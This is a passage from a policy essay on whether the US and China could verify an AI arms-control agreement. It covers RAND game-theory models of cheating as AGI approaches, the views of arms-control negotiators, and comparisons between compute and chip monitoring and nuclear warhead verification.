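Two nuclear powers can usually expect to face each other for decades. Some AI developers and governments, however, think that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, will gain a lasting advantage. Their incentive to cheat on an agreement would then grow as AGI came closer.

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, 2026) models this as a two-stage game. Each country first decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry. The countries then interact repeatedly until AGI arrives, each time choosing to comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret.

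A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the approach of AGI matters. Suppose an agreement is worth 2 points a month to each side, secret cheating is worth 10 points, and the other side has a 50% chance of detecting cheating and ending the agreement. With 12 months left before AGI, a cheater can expect to lose 0.5 × 2 × 12 = 12 points, more than the 10 gained by cheating. With 6 months left, the expected loss is only 6 points, so cheating is worthwhile. With 4 months left, even a cheater certain to be caught would lose only 8 points, so no improvement in monitoring could deter cheating.

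Sytsma and Moon therefore recommend penalties or rewards that continue after AGI arrives. It is hard to see how anyone could guarantee these, because a country that gained a decisive advantage might ignore them. Fear of a catastrophe helps somewhat, because a country that expects to suffer from an accident with its own AI has a reason not to cheat, but it does not deter a country that thinks it can win safely.

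Sytsma and Moon's finding about domestic oversight is more immediately useful. A government that doesn't know what its own AI companies are doing cannot prove to a rival that they are complying. Chip registers, licences and audits would therefore help prepare for an agreement even if a government introduced them for domestic reasons. The country that finds openness more costly limits how much is possible, so Sytsma and Moon suggest that one side might help the other pay for monitoring.

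The results depend on the game's setup, which is based on theory and earlier research, not on the behaviour of real AI rivals. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts with a game that the United States and China play only once. Both would do best by cooperating, but each has a reason to sabotage the other, whatever the other does. If they play repeatedly, restraint becomes possible because each can punish the other later. The disagreement about AI treaties is partly about which game is more realistic.

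China also has less computing power than the United States, about one-seventh as much by one estimate, according to Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. Some major nuclear agreements, by contrast, rested on rough equality and on each side's ability to destroy the other. A country that believes it is winning has less reason to stop, and one that is behind may suspect that a limit is meant to keep it there. Chinese state media described Amodei's proposal for a global slowdown as an attempt to keep China behind. Daley thinks an exchange of warnings is still plausible if neither side is confident that a lead would last.

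### What negotiators expect

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the AI risk company Gladstone AI, interviewed arms control negotiators and published the results as "Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty". In a podcast with Liron Shapira, Jeremie Harris said his own main reason for agreeing is that the US Senate would have to ratify a treaty.

Arms limits do not always need a treaty, which two-thirds of the Senate must approve. Some of the 1972 missile limits were in an interim agreement that Congress approved by ordinary majorities. The Harris brothers think that an AI accident will eventually kill large numbers of people, and that Trump and Xi will then negotiate a slowdown directly. Jeremie Harris said that the technology to verify such a deal with confidence does not exist today. The brothers are therefore pessimistic about a treaty, but they still want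 governments to have verification and enforcement tools ready.

In WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), Seth Center, who led the American delegation at the 2024 talks, said the Chinese side was courteous but looked for diplomatic advantage instead of taking the risks seriously. This is one side's account. Center also thought conditions had changed, because more Chinese researchers now took the risks seriously and China had the confidence of having several capable models of its own. But he warned that Beijing might see American worries about safety as a chance to sell its models around the world.

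Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, told the Hindustan Times before the September summit that concrete joint steps were unlikely and might require an accident or a crisis first. The Harris brothers expect a similar sequence. If they are right, it would be useful for researchers to know what they could install within weeks of such a crisis. Inspectors arrived at Votkinsk quickly, but their X-ray machine wasn't ready until much later.

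### Where AI researchers have it easier

Warhead researchers need permission to work with secret objects, and they often can't publish the most important results. AI researchers can test recomputation or power monitoring on an openly available model, and anyone with similar chips can repeat the work. Kimpson could try to fool his own detector and publish exactly how he did it. A warhead laboratory that found a comparable weakness would first have to check whether publishing it would reveal anything about a weapon.

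Researchers can also buy or rent AI chips and adapt commercial network taps, whereas universities can't buy plutonium pits. This should make experiments quicker and let researchers in China, Europe and the United States test the same equipment without sending it across a border, although export controls restrict which chips China can buy. But small experiments can't show what happens in a data centre with 100,000 chips. To study that, researchers need the cooperation of companies, whose largest models and data centres are nearly as closed to outsiders as a weapons plant.

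AI companies have a commercial reason to help with verification because their customers want to know which model they are paying for, although those customers would accept weaker security than a rival government would. Nuclear verification has no similar commercial incentive, because warheads are not sold to customers who want proof that they are genuine.

Chip production is unusually concentrated as well. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Inspectors could start counting at the factory, much as warhead researchers proposed starting the chain of custody at the missile base. McNamara compares this with tracking weapons-grade uranium and plutonium. But this advantage will shrink the longer governments wait to begin counting, because millions of chips have already left the factory, smugglers have moved some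 of them into China, and China is building up its own production.

### Disputed facts and disputed importance

Critics and advocates of the nuclear comparison agree on more than their conclusions suggest, and differ mostly on how much the differences between nuclear weapons and AI matter. Fujimoto and Benz list private ownership, the digital nature of AI and its speed as serious obstacles, but they still use nuclear arms control as their model and want AI researchers to work on it. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, calls it a "category error" to apply methods for counting and capping weapons to a general-purpose technology. Both descriptions of AI are compatible with Baker's optimistic finding, which assumed that researchers would first solve the privacy problem. He also expected governments to be less willing to bear the costs of verification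 for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they cared less about the risks.

Some disagreements are about facts that researchers can measure. Fujimoto and Benz say that AI advances happen in small laboratories and computing clusters, while Daley describes a leading training run as a large and visible industrial event. Both descriptions can be true of different kinds of work, but an agreement on training would be much easier to verify if the most dangerous advances needed large sites. Researchers can test whether they do by measuring how much computing it takes to reproduce a leading model's abilities a year or two later. They can also measure how much information a monitoring system leaks and how often a determined host can fool it.

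No experiment can settle whether China would cheat or whether American companies would be more honest. A government would have to judge that from the other side's past conduct and what it could gain by cheating. Better monitoring matters most when that judgement is uncertain, because it would not persuade someone who believes any agreement with China is a trap, and someone who trusts China completely would not need it.
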